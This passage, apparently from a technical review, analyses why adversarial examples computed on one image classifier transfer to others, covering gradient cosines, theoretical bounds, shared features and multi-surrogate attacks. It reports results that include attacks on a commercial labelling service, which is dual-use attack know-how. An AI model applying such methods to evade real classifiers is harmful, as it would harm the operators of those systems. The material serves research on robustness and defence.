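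The cosines are also averages over 100 images, and images with a higher cosine need a smaller change, but this variation probably can't explain the surplus by itself. In the third row, if every image were equally far from the boundary, a change of 23.5 levels would be enough for images with a cosine of at least 0.066. For 80% of images to reach that cosine while the average stayed at 0.02, the other 20% would need an average of about −0.16. That would be hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' statement that the gradients are orthogonal for most images.

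An iterated attack strains the rule further, because both gradients change as the image moves. If each step has length $\alpha$, the total rise is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx \alpha \sum_t \|h(x_t)\|_2\, \cos\big(g(x_t),\, h(x_t)\big)$$

The cosine at the original image is only the first term of this sum. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) provides some evidence that the later terms matter. It studied attacks that randomly resize the image before computing each gradient. In all eight surrogate–target pairs, whether resizing changed the attack's outcome on an image was linked to how much the signs of the two gradients agreed on average over the attack's ten steps, although the average association was only 0.22. Sign agreement at the original image showed no such link in any pair.

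### Why transfer is not symmetric

The cosine between two networks' gradients is the same whichever network is the surrogate, but the transfer rate can depend heavily on that choice. Wu and colleagues used an iterated attack to make adversarial examples on DenseNet-121, and these fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images. Examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%.

The first-order rule allows the required step length to change when the two networks swap roles, because it contains the length of the target's gradient but not the surrogate's. The networks may also differ in how much the loss has to rise before the label changes. In the four-input example, a step along the surrogate's gradient needs a length of 1.55 to flip the target's label, while a step along the target's gradient flips the surrogate's label at 1.26.

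Under the maximum-norm budget that Wu and colleagues used, even the share of the white-box effect that transfers depends on which model the attack is computed on. The four-input surrogate's sign step has no effect on the target, but a sign step of the same size computed on the target lowers the surrogate's score by 0.1, a seventh of the largest possible reduction.

These differences could explain the result if VGG-13 were a much easier target than DenseNet-121. We can check this by attacking both from the same surrogate.

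| Surrogate | Target | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-18 | VGG-13 | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | 41.1% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | 33.2% | 46.9% |

Most of the asymmetry probably comes from VGG-13 being a poor surrogate, since the two targets are about equally easy to fool when the ResNets are the surrogates. Iterated attacks computed on VGG-13 fooled VGG-16 on 90.7% of images, but ResNet-101 on only 10.8% and DenseNet-161 on 11.7%. Taking more steps made attacks from VGG-13 on DenseNet-121 less successful, but it helped attacks from DenseNet-121 on VGG-13.

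The small ripples that Wu and colleagues say cause noisy gradients could produce such an asymmetry. At a single point, ripples in either network lower the cosine between the gradients, which is the same whichever network is the surrogate. Over a long step, the target's ripples mostly cancel out, but the attacker has still used part of the perturbation budget to follow the surrogate's ripples. An attack from the network with the stronger ripples is therefore less effective.

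Suppose the smooth part makes up 20% of the squared length of DenseNet-121's gradient but 2% of VGG-13's, and the two smooth parts have a cosine of 0.5. The cosine between the full gradients is then $0.5\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.02}$, or 0.03, whichever model is the surrogate. Over a long step, the relevant cosine is between the surrogate's full gradient and the target's smooth part. This is $0.5\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.22, for attacks from DenseNet-121 and $0.5\sqrt{0.02}$, or 0.07, from VGG-13.

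Averaging gradients over noisy copies should then help VGG-13 more than DenseNet-121, and in percentage points it did. In a comparison with 100 gradient computations per image, averaging raised the transfer rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 from 24.1% to 49.2%, and the rate in the other direction from 62.2% to 82.2%. Averaging 20 copies removes only some of the ripples, so we can't tell whether the remaining gap of 33 percentage points also has another cause.

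A difference in depth can also make transfer asymmetric. Wu and colleagues found that on MNIST, one-step attacks computed on a network with two hidden layers fooled a network with eight hidden layers on 49.4% of images, compared with 29.2% in the other direction. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks computed on simpler surrogates transfer better.

### Guaranteed bounds on transfer

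The first-order rule is an approximation. *TRS* (2021) proves lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer, which it defines as the probability that both networks classify the original image correctly and misclassify the altered one. The bounds use the lowest cosine $\underline{S}$ and the highest cosine $\overline{S}$ over all inputs and labels, instead of an average. They also assume that both networks are $\beta$-smooth, meaning that a network's gradients at any two inputs differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the inputs.

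An assumption like this is necessary because the decision boundaries of two networks can be arbitrarily close while their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. An example is the pair of functions $u + z(v)$ and $u - z(v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the inputs and $z$ is a tiny zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1. Wherever one gradient is $(1, 1)$, the other is $(1, -1)$, so their cosine is 0. But both functions are nearly equal to $u$, so a step along either gradient that is long compared with the zigzag changes both by almost the same amount. Under the first-order rule, the step would not change the other function.

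For untargeted attacks with an L2 budget $\epsilon$, the lower bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$$

Here $F$ is the surrogate and $G$ the target, $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the probability that the attack fails on the surrogate, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the networks' error rates on unaltered inputs. The constant $c_F$ is roughly the smallest distance at which a linear loss would rise enough to change the label on the surrogate, and $c_G$ is roughly the largest such distance for the target. Both include a correction for curvature.

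The square root is the distance between two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is $\underline{S}$. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the whole difference between the two gradient directions works against the attacker. At cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, the square root is between 1.39 and 1.41.

To see whether the bound guarantees anything at these values, suppose that the attack always succeeds on the surrogate and that neither network makes errors on unaltered inputs. Let $c_G$ be 0, since *TRS* describes the corresponding constant in its bound for targeted attacks as small. The lower bound then simplifies to

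$$\frac{c_F}{\epsilon} - \sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$$

Since the attack succeeds within its budget, $c_F/\epsilon$ is less than 1. The bound is therefore below $1 - 1.39 = -0.39$, which is uninformative because every probability is at least 0. The bound can be positive only if the cosine is above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees) for every input and label. The measured cosines are averages, so the lowest cosine over all inputs must be smaller than those values.

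A sufficiently negative $c_G$ could make the bound positive, but then, on every input, the target would have to give some wrong label a higher probability after the attack than it gave the true label before. We would then be assuming much of the success that the bound is supposed to guarantee. Increasing the budget doesn't help either, because it lowers $c_F/\epsilon$ when $c_F$ stays the same, which weakens the guarantee. In practice, though, larger changes usually transfer better.

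*TRS* also proves a lower bound that doesn't use gradients. If both networks have low error and the altered images have nearly the same distribution as natural ones, an attack that fools one network will probably fool the other. But if an attack succeeds on an accurate network, the two distributions must differ substantially. Suppose both networks misclassify 5% of natural images, and the attack fools the surrogate on 90% of images without changing their true labels. The surrogate then misclassifies at least 90% of altered images but only 5% of natural ones, so the distributions differ by at least 0.85. The theorem limits the attack's failure rate on the target to the sum of its failure rate on the surrogate, the two networks' error rates and the difference between the distributions. That sum is at least 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.85 = 1.05. A failure rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so this bound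 also guarantees nothing.

The upper bound is more useful to a defender, because it states when transfer must be rare:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on unaltered inputs, $B$ is a limit on the length of their gradients, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss of either network for any wrong label on any input. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive. The square root arises because no change can point closely along two very different directions. If the gradients are at right angles, any change is at least 45 degrees from one of them, so it has at most 71% of the largest possible first-order effect on that network.

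Lowering $\overline{S}$ from 1 to 0 reduces the factor after $\epsilon B$ only from 2 to 1.71. For example, if both networks have an average loss of 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 5, $\epsilon B$ is 2, and the curvature term is negligible, the bound is 20% for identical gradients and 12.6% for orthogonal ones. Halving $\epsilon B$ while keeping the gradients identical lowers the bound to 6.7%. If $\epsilon B$ is raised to 3, the denominator is negative even for orthogonal gradients, and the bound no longer applies.

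Ordinary image classifiers don't satisfy the conditions. A single natural image that either network confidently misclassifies makes $\ell_{\min}$ nearly zero and the denominator negative. The gradient of a ReLU network also jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so no finite $\beta$ holds for all inputs.

The upper bound can't explain asymmetry either, because its proof holds for any change within the budget, whichever network the attacker used to compute it. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* gives the surrogate and the target separate values of $\beta$ and $B$, which is more realistic because a defender can usually control only the target. Even when the two networks share these values, the bound shows why training methods based on it penalize both large gradients around each image and similarity between networks.

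## Why attacks transfer although the gradients barely agree

One-step attacks on ImageNet fool other networks far more often than you would expect from the small cosines between the networks' gradients. The networks must therefore share something that isn't visible in their gradients at the original image. Some researchers look for it in the shape of the decision regions, and others in the training images.

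### Many harmful directions around one image

The loss rises in many directions besides that of the gradient. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, work out how many of these directions can be perpendicular to one another. The squares of the gradient's cosines with a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. So at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, and an input space with enough dimensions contains that many. For $\alpha = 0.15$ the limit is 44 directions, each about 81 degrees from the gradient. To first order, a step along any of them raises the loss about 15% as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

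Two networks can share many such directions even if their gradients are at right angles. Let $\rho$ be their gradient cosine. The direction halfway between the gradients has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each, which is 0.71 for $\rho = 0$. If we spread perpendicular directions evenly around this halfway direction, the number that can have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with both gradients is

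$$\frac{1+\rho}{2\alpha^2}$$

For $\rho = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.15$ this gives 22 shared directions, half as many as one network has alone.

The four-input classifiers show the same thing on a small scale. Their gradients are 85 degrees apart, yet a step of length 0.18 in the direction halfway between them flips both labels. That isn't much longer than the steps of 0.10 and 0.13 needed along the classifiers' own gradients. But an attacker who sees only the surrogate can't compute the halfway direction.

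So shared harmful directions are almost certain to exist, but we still need to explain why attackers hit them without seeing the target. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues spread perpendicular directions around the gradient of a small fully connected network and took a step of length 5 along each. On average, 44 directions fooled that network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%.

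To first order, this shouldn't happen if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. If $k$ directions are spread evenly around the surrogate's gradient, their average cosine with the target's gradient is only $\rho/\sqrt{k}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two gradients. With $\rho = 0.02$ and $k = 44$ that is 0.003, so about as many directions should lower the target's loss as raise it. Tramèr and colleagues don't report gradient cosines, and networks trained on such a simple task may agree better than ImageNet networks do. The linear approximation may also fail over steps as large as theirs. A step of length 5 changes each pixel by a root-mean-square 18% of the brightness range, about twice as much as the one-step attacks on ImageNet.

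Two convolutional networks shared much less. Of 15 directions that fooled the surrogate, only two fooled the target, yet mixtures still fooled it 63% of the time. This is probably because a mixture with positive weights points much closer to the surrogate's gradient than any single direction does, and a step along the gradient transferred in 68% of cases. For these networks, the gradient direction seems to matter more than the size of the shared subspace.

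### What theory guarantees for simple classifiers

A shared direction can also come from the training data. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove this for linear classifiers that label every training example correctly. Each such classifier has a margin $\gamma$, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. Let $w^*$ be the weights of the classifier with the largest possible margin, $\gamma^*$, scaled to length 1. A standard result writes $w^*$ as a weighted sum of training examples, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where the labels $y_i$ are +1 or −1, no $\alpha_i$ is negative, and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other correct classifier with weights $w$ of length 1 and constant $b$,

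$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma^*}$$

The inequality holds because $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$ is at least $\gamma$ for every example. The last step applies the same calculation to $w^*$ itself. The cosine between $w$ and $w^*$ is therefore positive, so moving an example far enough along $w^*$, away from its own label, makes every correct linear classifier misclassify it.

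Suppose two of the classifiers have margins of 60% of the maximum. Each is then within 53 degrees of $w^*$, but the two may be up to 106 degrees apart. Their gradients can therefore be perpendicular even though shifting inputs in a direction that depends only on the data harms both.

Charles and colleagues extend the result to classifiers trained on independent samples of the same kind of data. If both classifiers are right and confident on most of their training examples, then with high probability a single direction is harmful to both on a large part of each training set. The theorem puts no limit on the length of the step, so the change may be large enough for a person to notice.

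They also cover networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose output weights are all nonnegative. The region such a network labels −1 is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. A line from a training example labelled −1 to one labelled +1 leaves this region. Because the region is convex, a line in the same direction from any other point inside must also leave it. This direction therefore fools every such network on every input it labels −1. The argument doesn't work for inputs labelled +1, or for ordinary networks, which have output weights of both signs.

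The direction that fools these networks also fools linear classifiers, but the direction $w^*$ doesn't always fool the networks. Charles and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on MNIST, where they trained 50 convolutional networks and 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 random training images. Adversarial examples made on the networks fooled the linear classifiers far more often than random noise did, but examples made on the linear classifiers fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. This seems to conflict with Demontis and colleagues, who found that simpler surrogates are better. The results may differ partly because Demontis and colleagues compared simpler and more complex versions of the same kind of classifier, whereas Charles and colleagues used surrogates and targets of different kinds.

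None of this shows that an attack computed on one classifier will reach another. For linear models, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calculate exactly what such an attack does. (A Rashomon set contains all the models of one kind that are nearly as accurate as the best.) If an attacker with an L2 budget $\eta$ attacks a model with weights $\hat w$, the average loss of another model with weights $w$ on the attacked data is

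$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi\big(y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \eta\,\|w\|_2 \cos(w, \hat w)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. With the exponential loss $\phi(z) = e^{-z}$ and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies the loss by $e^{\eta\cos(w,\hat w)}$. For $\eta = 2$, the attacked model's loss rises more than sevenfold, while that of a model at a cosine of 0.02 rises by 4%.

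Nearly perpendicular gradients therefore prevent gradient attacks from transferring between linear models, even when some direction is harmful to both. If attacks transfer between deep networks whose gradients have equally small cosines, the cause must be how the networks behave away from the original image.

### How close the boundaries lie

Tramèr and colleagues measured this behaviour for several kinds of MNIST classifier. They started at each test image and moved in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another digit, or a random point that the classifier assigned to another digit. In each case they recorded the distance at which the predicted label changed. They then compared the distance from the image to two classifiers' boundaries with the distance between those boundaries along the same line.

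For most pairs of classifiers, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions. When the surrogate was a neural network, its boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction and 0.32 from the boundary of a second network. An attack that barely crosses the first boundary can fall short of the second, but a step of length 5 goes far past both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries was 0.63, still small enough for the attack to succeed.

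The measurement along the adversarial direction shows little more than that attacks transfer. The measurements along the other two directions are better evidence, because no attack was used to choose those directions. They match Liu and colleagues' slices, where the five networks' regions had nearly the same outline. However, when Tramèr and colleagues used a linear support vector machine as the surrogate, the boundaries were much further apart in the adversarial direction, which they attribute to how they trained it.

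If transfer depends on overshooting, attacks that minimize the change to an image should transfer poorly, and they do. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a method that searches only the region around an image where the surrogate is exactly linear. It can find smaller harmful changes than a gradient step, but only 17% of its adversarial examples fooled the second network, compared with about 95% of those from the gradient step.

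The data are an obvious possible reason the boundaries are close. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues made a perturbation without using any network. They computed the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then moved each image a distance of 4 in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. People could still read the digits, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
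|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four classifiers are sensitive to this direction, the convolutional network least. They also found that every linear or quadratic classifier whose weights did not line up with the difference between the averages was inaccurate on this task. Learning to classify these images accurately therefore makes any classifier of these two types somewhat vulnerable.

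Tramèr and colleagues then altered the data so that adversarial examples no longer transferred. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. The product of the two pixels then identifies the digit perfectly, which a quadratic classifier can use but a linear one can't. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two types of classifier. Afterwards both were still easy to fool, but neither one's adversarial examples fooled the other. So even between two accurate, easily fooled classifiers, adversarial examples transfer only if both rely on the same patterns in the data.

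### Shared features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) bases its explanation on such patterns. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker with a given budget can destroy or reverse this correlation. Standard training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person would notice it. Since these features are in the data, different networks should learn similar ones, and an input change that manipulates them should fool all these networks.

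To show that non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They turned each CIFAR-10 training image into a targeted adversarial example against a standard ResNet-50, changing the pixel values by at most about 2.3 brightness levels in root-mean-square terms, and labelled it with the attack's target class. For example, a picture of a dog, altered so that the ResNet-50 classified it as a cat, went into the new training set as a cat. They then trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

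They chose the new labels at random in one version and replaced each label with the next one on the list in the other, so that every dog was labeled a frog, for example. The second version is the harder test, because a network that relied on the visible object would learn the shifted labels and misclassify every ordinary test image. The new networks still reached 63.3% accuracy with random labels and 43.7% with shifted labels, where guessing gives 10%. The tiny perturbations must have contained information that networks can use to recognize real cats and frogs.

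Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The architectures that learned most from these images were, after ordinary training, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This correlation is what the explanation predicts, but it is based on only five architectures and doesn't show that shared features are the only cause of transfer.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with adversarial examples that contain no such features. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), Nakkiran's attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while holding a group of identically trained networks at the correct one. The resulting examples fool the attacked network and hardly any others. Crawford and colleagues repeated both relabelling experiments with ordinary examples and with non-transferring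 ones.

| Training images | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring adversarial examples | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The networks learned nothing useful from the examples that don't transfer. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that non-robust features needn't explain all adversarial examples. But Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples that lost their ability to fool other networks also lost their useful information.

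Crawford and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of adversarial example, probably with no sharp boundary between them. One kind manipulates features of the data, and the other, which they call "adversarial bugs", exploits blind spots of a single trained network. To tell them apart, they train four more networks from other seeds and measure how much the adversarial change alters their average output. They divide this by the typical difference between the outputs for two unaltered images with the same pair of labels. A value near 1 means that the adversarial change alters the output about as much as switching to an image with the other label would, and a value near 0 means that it has almost no effect on these networks.

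The table shows what share of the successful targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 had a value below 0.1, for standard training and for sharpness-aware minimization.

| Largest change per pixel value | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 brightness level | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 levels | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 levels | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 levels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Small attacks on the standard network mostly exploit weaknesses specific to that network, while attacks of 8 levels almost never do. This would explain why Liu and colleagues' smallest perturbations rarely transferred.

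The measure can't by itself prove that features cause transfer, because it counts a change as a feature exactly when other networks react to it. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for differences between ordinary and non-transferring adversarial examples that don't involve other networks. They applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training, and 95% of the ordinary examples kept the attacker's label. Of the non-transferring examples, only 4% kept it and 86% returned to the original label. The loss also had a much sharper minimum around the non-transferring examples. Both observations fit the small ripples that Wu and colleagues describe.

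Sharpness-aware minimization seems to remove the ripples without changing the features. The change needed to manipulate features had an average length of 0.38 with both this method and standard training, but 1.61 with adversarial training. Removing the ripples would also explain why the method makes the gradients and decision regions of different networks more alike.

### Whether anyone can predict a single transfer

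High average transfer rates may be of little use to an attacker who gets only one attempt, such as someone trying to pass an airport's face recognition. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that such an attacker needs to know in advance whether a particular example will work. They claim that knowing this is practically impossible without the target's weights, so transfer attacks are a much smaller threat than most researchers believe.

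The experiments favored the attacker because the surrogate and the 100 targets had the same architecture, training data and training algorithm, and differed only in their random initial weights. On MNIST, with 100 adversarial examples made from each of 1,000 images, an example fooled 8% of the targets on average. On CIFAR-10, with 100 images and VGG-19 networks, the average was 36%.

These rates are low partly because the attack moves along the surrogate's boundary and so produces examples that lie only just beyond it. Such an example fools a target only if the target's boundary is at least as close. Since the attack finds places where the surrogate's boundary is unusually near, the target's will usually be further away. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attacks that go further past the surrogate's boundary. Liu and colleagues found that for each of their 100 images,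 some step along VGG-16's gradient fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. However, the steps needed were as large as 81 brightness levels, which is a very visible change.

The choice of surrogate also mattered. Katzir and Elovici trained a second surrogate from another seed and made matching examples on it with the same attack settings. Matching examples had the same outcome in 80% of cases, but in many of these neither example fooled any target. When at least one of the two examples fooled at least one target, the outcomes agreed in only 27% of cases. An attacker who tests an example on one network therefore learns little about whether it will fool another.

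But their own data suggest that the original image is a better predictor of transfer. On MNIST, the transfer rates of examples made from the same image had a standard deviation of only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.18 across all examples. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.19 and 0.45. Most of the variation is therefore between images, so an attacker who can train many stand-ins for the target could find out which images produce examples that transfer well. The attacker would then have good odds with some images, but rarely near-certainty, because very few MNIST images had examples that fooled at least 80% of the targets.

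The stand-ins would also have to resemble the target. When Katzir and Elovici replaced the targets with random forests, the average transfer rate on MNIST rose from 8% to 74%, but the correlation between an example's success on the forests and on the networks was only 0.24. Their conclusion holds for attackers who need certainty, but not for those who can try many images or accept failures.

### Targeted attacks as a test

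The explanations make different predictions about which wrong label a fooled network will give. If networks share only the boundary of the region with the correct label, an attack that moves an input out of this region on the surrogate should also do so on the target, but the target could give any wrong label. If an attack adds features that all networks associate with the attacker's chosen label, the target should give that label.

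Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. For each of 100 images, they chose a label far in meaning from the correct one, then optimized the image until a single network gave that label. This always succeeded, with changes of about 23 brightness levels. The other networks gave the chosen label on at most 4% of images, and on at most 5% when the changes were about 31 levels. The chosen label was among another network's five most probable labels at most 11% of the time.

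Targeted attacks can make another network mislabel a picture even when they don't produce the chosen label. Liu and colleagues sent the targeted examples they had made on VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with its own set of labels. They judged that 57% of the examples received labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2% received a label close to the chosen one.

This fits the shared outline much better than the strong version of the feature explanation. It also fits the theorem by Charles and colleagues for linear classifiers with many labels. Moving an input along the theorem's shared direction lowers the score of the correct label relative to one particular other label, but the score of a third label may rise even faster, and with a thousand labels there are many candidates. The theorem therefore guarantees an error, but not which wrong label the classifier picks.

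But the wrong labels aren't arbitrary either. Liu and colleagues ran three untargeted attacks on VGG-16. When an attack fooled both networks of a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in 13% to 43% of cases, depending on the pair and the attack. That is well above chance, and a shared outline alone doesn't predict it.

With each of the three attacks, every pair of ResNets agreed on the wrong label more often (24% to 43% of cases) than any ResNet agreed with VGG-16 (16% to 23%), although only VGG-16 was used to make the examples. If the perturbation carried VGG-16's wrong label over to the other networks, their agreement with VGG-16 should be the highest. So the wrong label seems to depend at least as much on the target's own decision regions around the image as on the surrogate used to make the perturbation. Untargeted attacks also tend to lead to labels that are easy to reach from the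 original image, and the same labels are probably easy to reach in similar networks.

Networks agree on the wrong label more often when there are only ten labels. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments on CIFAR-10, the target gave the same wrong label as the surrogate for 23% of all examples, nearly two thirds of those that transferred. On MNIST, it did so for 2% of all examples, a quarter of those that transferred. A random choice among the nine wrong labels would match the surrogate's in a ninth of cases.

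In the relabelling experiments, Ilyas and colleagues used targeted perturbations, and the new networks learned the attacker's labels from them. This is compatible with the poor transfer of targeted examples if each perturbation contains a weak pattern that belongs to the chosen label and a much stronger part that is specific to the surrogate. A network trained on tens of thousands of images can learn a weak pattern that recurs in all of them, even if the pattern is too weak in any one image to make another network give that label. This weaker version of the feature explanation also fits the small but positive gradient cosines. It implies that many networks share some directions towards a chosen label. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues got far more targeted examples to transfer when they computed them on four networks at once.

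## Choosing and combining surrogates

An attack computed on several networks at once transfers better than an attack computed on just one, because averaging their gradients cancels much of what is peculiar to each network. How the attacker trains a surrogate also affects how much of its gradient is peculiar to it, and attacks transfer better when that part is smaller.

### Averaging several gradients

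Scale every network's gradient at an image to length 1, and suppose that each consists of a part that all networks share and a part of its own:

$$g_i = \sqrt{\rho}\; s + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; n_i$$

The vectors $s$ and $n_i$ have length 1. The $n_i$ are at right angles to $s$ and to each other, which is nearly true of independent directions in an image space. The cosine between any two gradients is then $\rho$. In the mean of $k$ gradients, the shared part stays the same and the rest shrinks:

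$$\bar g = \sqrt{\rho}\; s + \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i, \qquad \|\bar g\|_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

The gradient $h$ of an unseen network has a dot product of $\rho$ with this mean, because only the shared part contributes. Dividing by the length of the mean gives the cosine:

$$\cos(\bar g, h) = \frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

For $\rho = 0.03$, a typical value for two ImageNet networks, the cosine grows as follows.

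| Surrogates | Cosine with an unseen network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.057 |
| 16 | 0.100 |
| 64 | 0.141 |
| 256 | 0.163 |
| No limit | 0.173 |

By the first-order rule, using four surrogates nearly doubles the attack's effect on the target, and adding more can't raise it beyond about six times the effect with one. As surrogates are added, the cosine between their average gradient and the target's gradient approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$. With unlimited surrogates the attacker would know $s$ exactly, but the target's gradient would still lie mostly along its own $n$, which averaging over surrogates can't remove.

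The formula applies when every surrogate counts equally. If their gradients have different lengths $w_i$, the longer ones dominate the sum, and an effective number of surrogates, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, replaces $k$. Three gradients of length 1 and one of length 5 count as only about 2.3 surrogates.

Averaging also weakens the attack on the surrogates themselves. The mean of four gradients has a cosine of 0.52 with each of the four, so a step along it has about half the effect on a network of a step along that network's own gradient. Liu and colleagues noticed that one-step attacks on four networks often failed on some of them, and suggested that the combined gradient was almost orthogonal to each network's own. If the four gradients had equal lengths, the angle would be only 59 degrees, so this explanation works only for networks with unusually short gradients.

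### Four surrogates against a fifth network

Liu and colleagues held out each of their five ImageNet networks in turn. They averaged the output probabilities of the other four and computed attacks on that average as if it were a single network's output.

Iterated untargeted attacks on several surrogates at once left the held-out network correct on at most 6% of images. Attacks on a single surrogate left other networks correct on 5% to 39% of images, even though they changed the images more, by about 23 brightness levels compared with 17.

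The targeted results allow a closer check of the geometry, because they vary more between networks. The networks don't all have the same cosine with each other, so the formula needs two averages: $a$, the average cosine between the surrogates and the target, and $r$, the average cosine between pairs of surrogates. The cosine between the surrogates' mean and the target is then

$$\frac{a\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

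The table shows what this gives for the cosines that Liu and colleagues measured, next to how often the held-out network gave the attacker's chosen label. All the changes were about 30 brightness levels.

| Held-out network | Calculated cosine | Chosen label, best single surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.049 | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.049 | 2% | 43% |
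| ResNet-50 | 0.044 | 2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 0.039 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.024 | 1% | 11% |

The three ResNets have the highest cosines and the highest success rates, and GoogLeNet has the lowest of both. We would expect this if the shared part of the gradient is what makes the attack succeed, but there are only five networks, and the cosines are for the untargeted loss.

Doubling the cosine can raise success from 2% to 30% or 40% because an attack either produces the target label or doesn't, and a single surrogate may fall just short on many images. Suppose the median image needs 2.4 times the effect that a single surrogate achieves, and two thirds of images need between 1.6 and 3.8 times that effect. If these requirements follow a lognormal distribution, a single surrogate succeeds on 2% of images, and doubling the effect raises this to about 30%.

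One-step attacks gained less. At 17.2 brightness levels, untargeted steps computed on four networks fooled the held-out one on 77% to 81% of images. Steps computed on a single surrogate needed 23.5 levels to reach an average of 82%. Using four surrogates therefore reduced the necessary step by a factor of at most about 1.4, whereas the formula predicts 1.9. Two equally weighted surrogates should give a factor of 1.4, so perhaps one or two networks with long gradients dominated the sum. One-step targeted attacks didn't improve, and produced the chosen label on at most 1% of images.

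Liu and colleagues also sent the targeted examples from four surrogates to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. Clarifai returned a label close to the target for 18% of them, compared with 2% of examples made on VGG-16 alone.

### From one surrogate to sixty-four

A different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 pretrained image classifiers of many designs and computed targeted attacks on random subsets of them. They tested the attacks on seven other networks, using 100 images, five chosen labels and a budget of 8 brightness levels per pixel value. The success rate followed

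$$\text{success} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to each target network and label. Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The mean squared errors of the fits imply that the line typically missed the measured rate by five or six points.

The geometric formula gives nearly the same pattern. For $\rho = 0.03$, each doubling from 4 to 64 surrogates adds between 0.019 and 0.023 to the cosine. With $k$ on a logarithmic axis, the curve is steepest at $k = (1-\rho)/(2\rho)$, which is about 16, so an experiment with 1 to 64 surrogates covers the part that looks most like a straight line. The curve then flattens, and the cosine rises by 0.014 from 64 to 128 surrogates and by 0.008 from 128 to 256.

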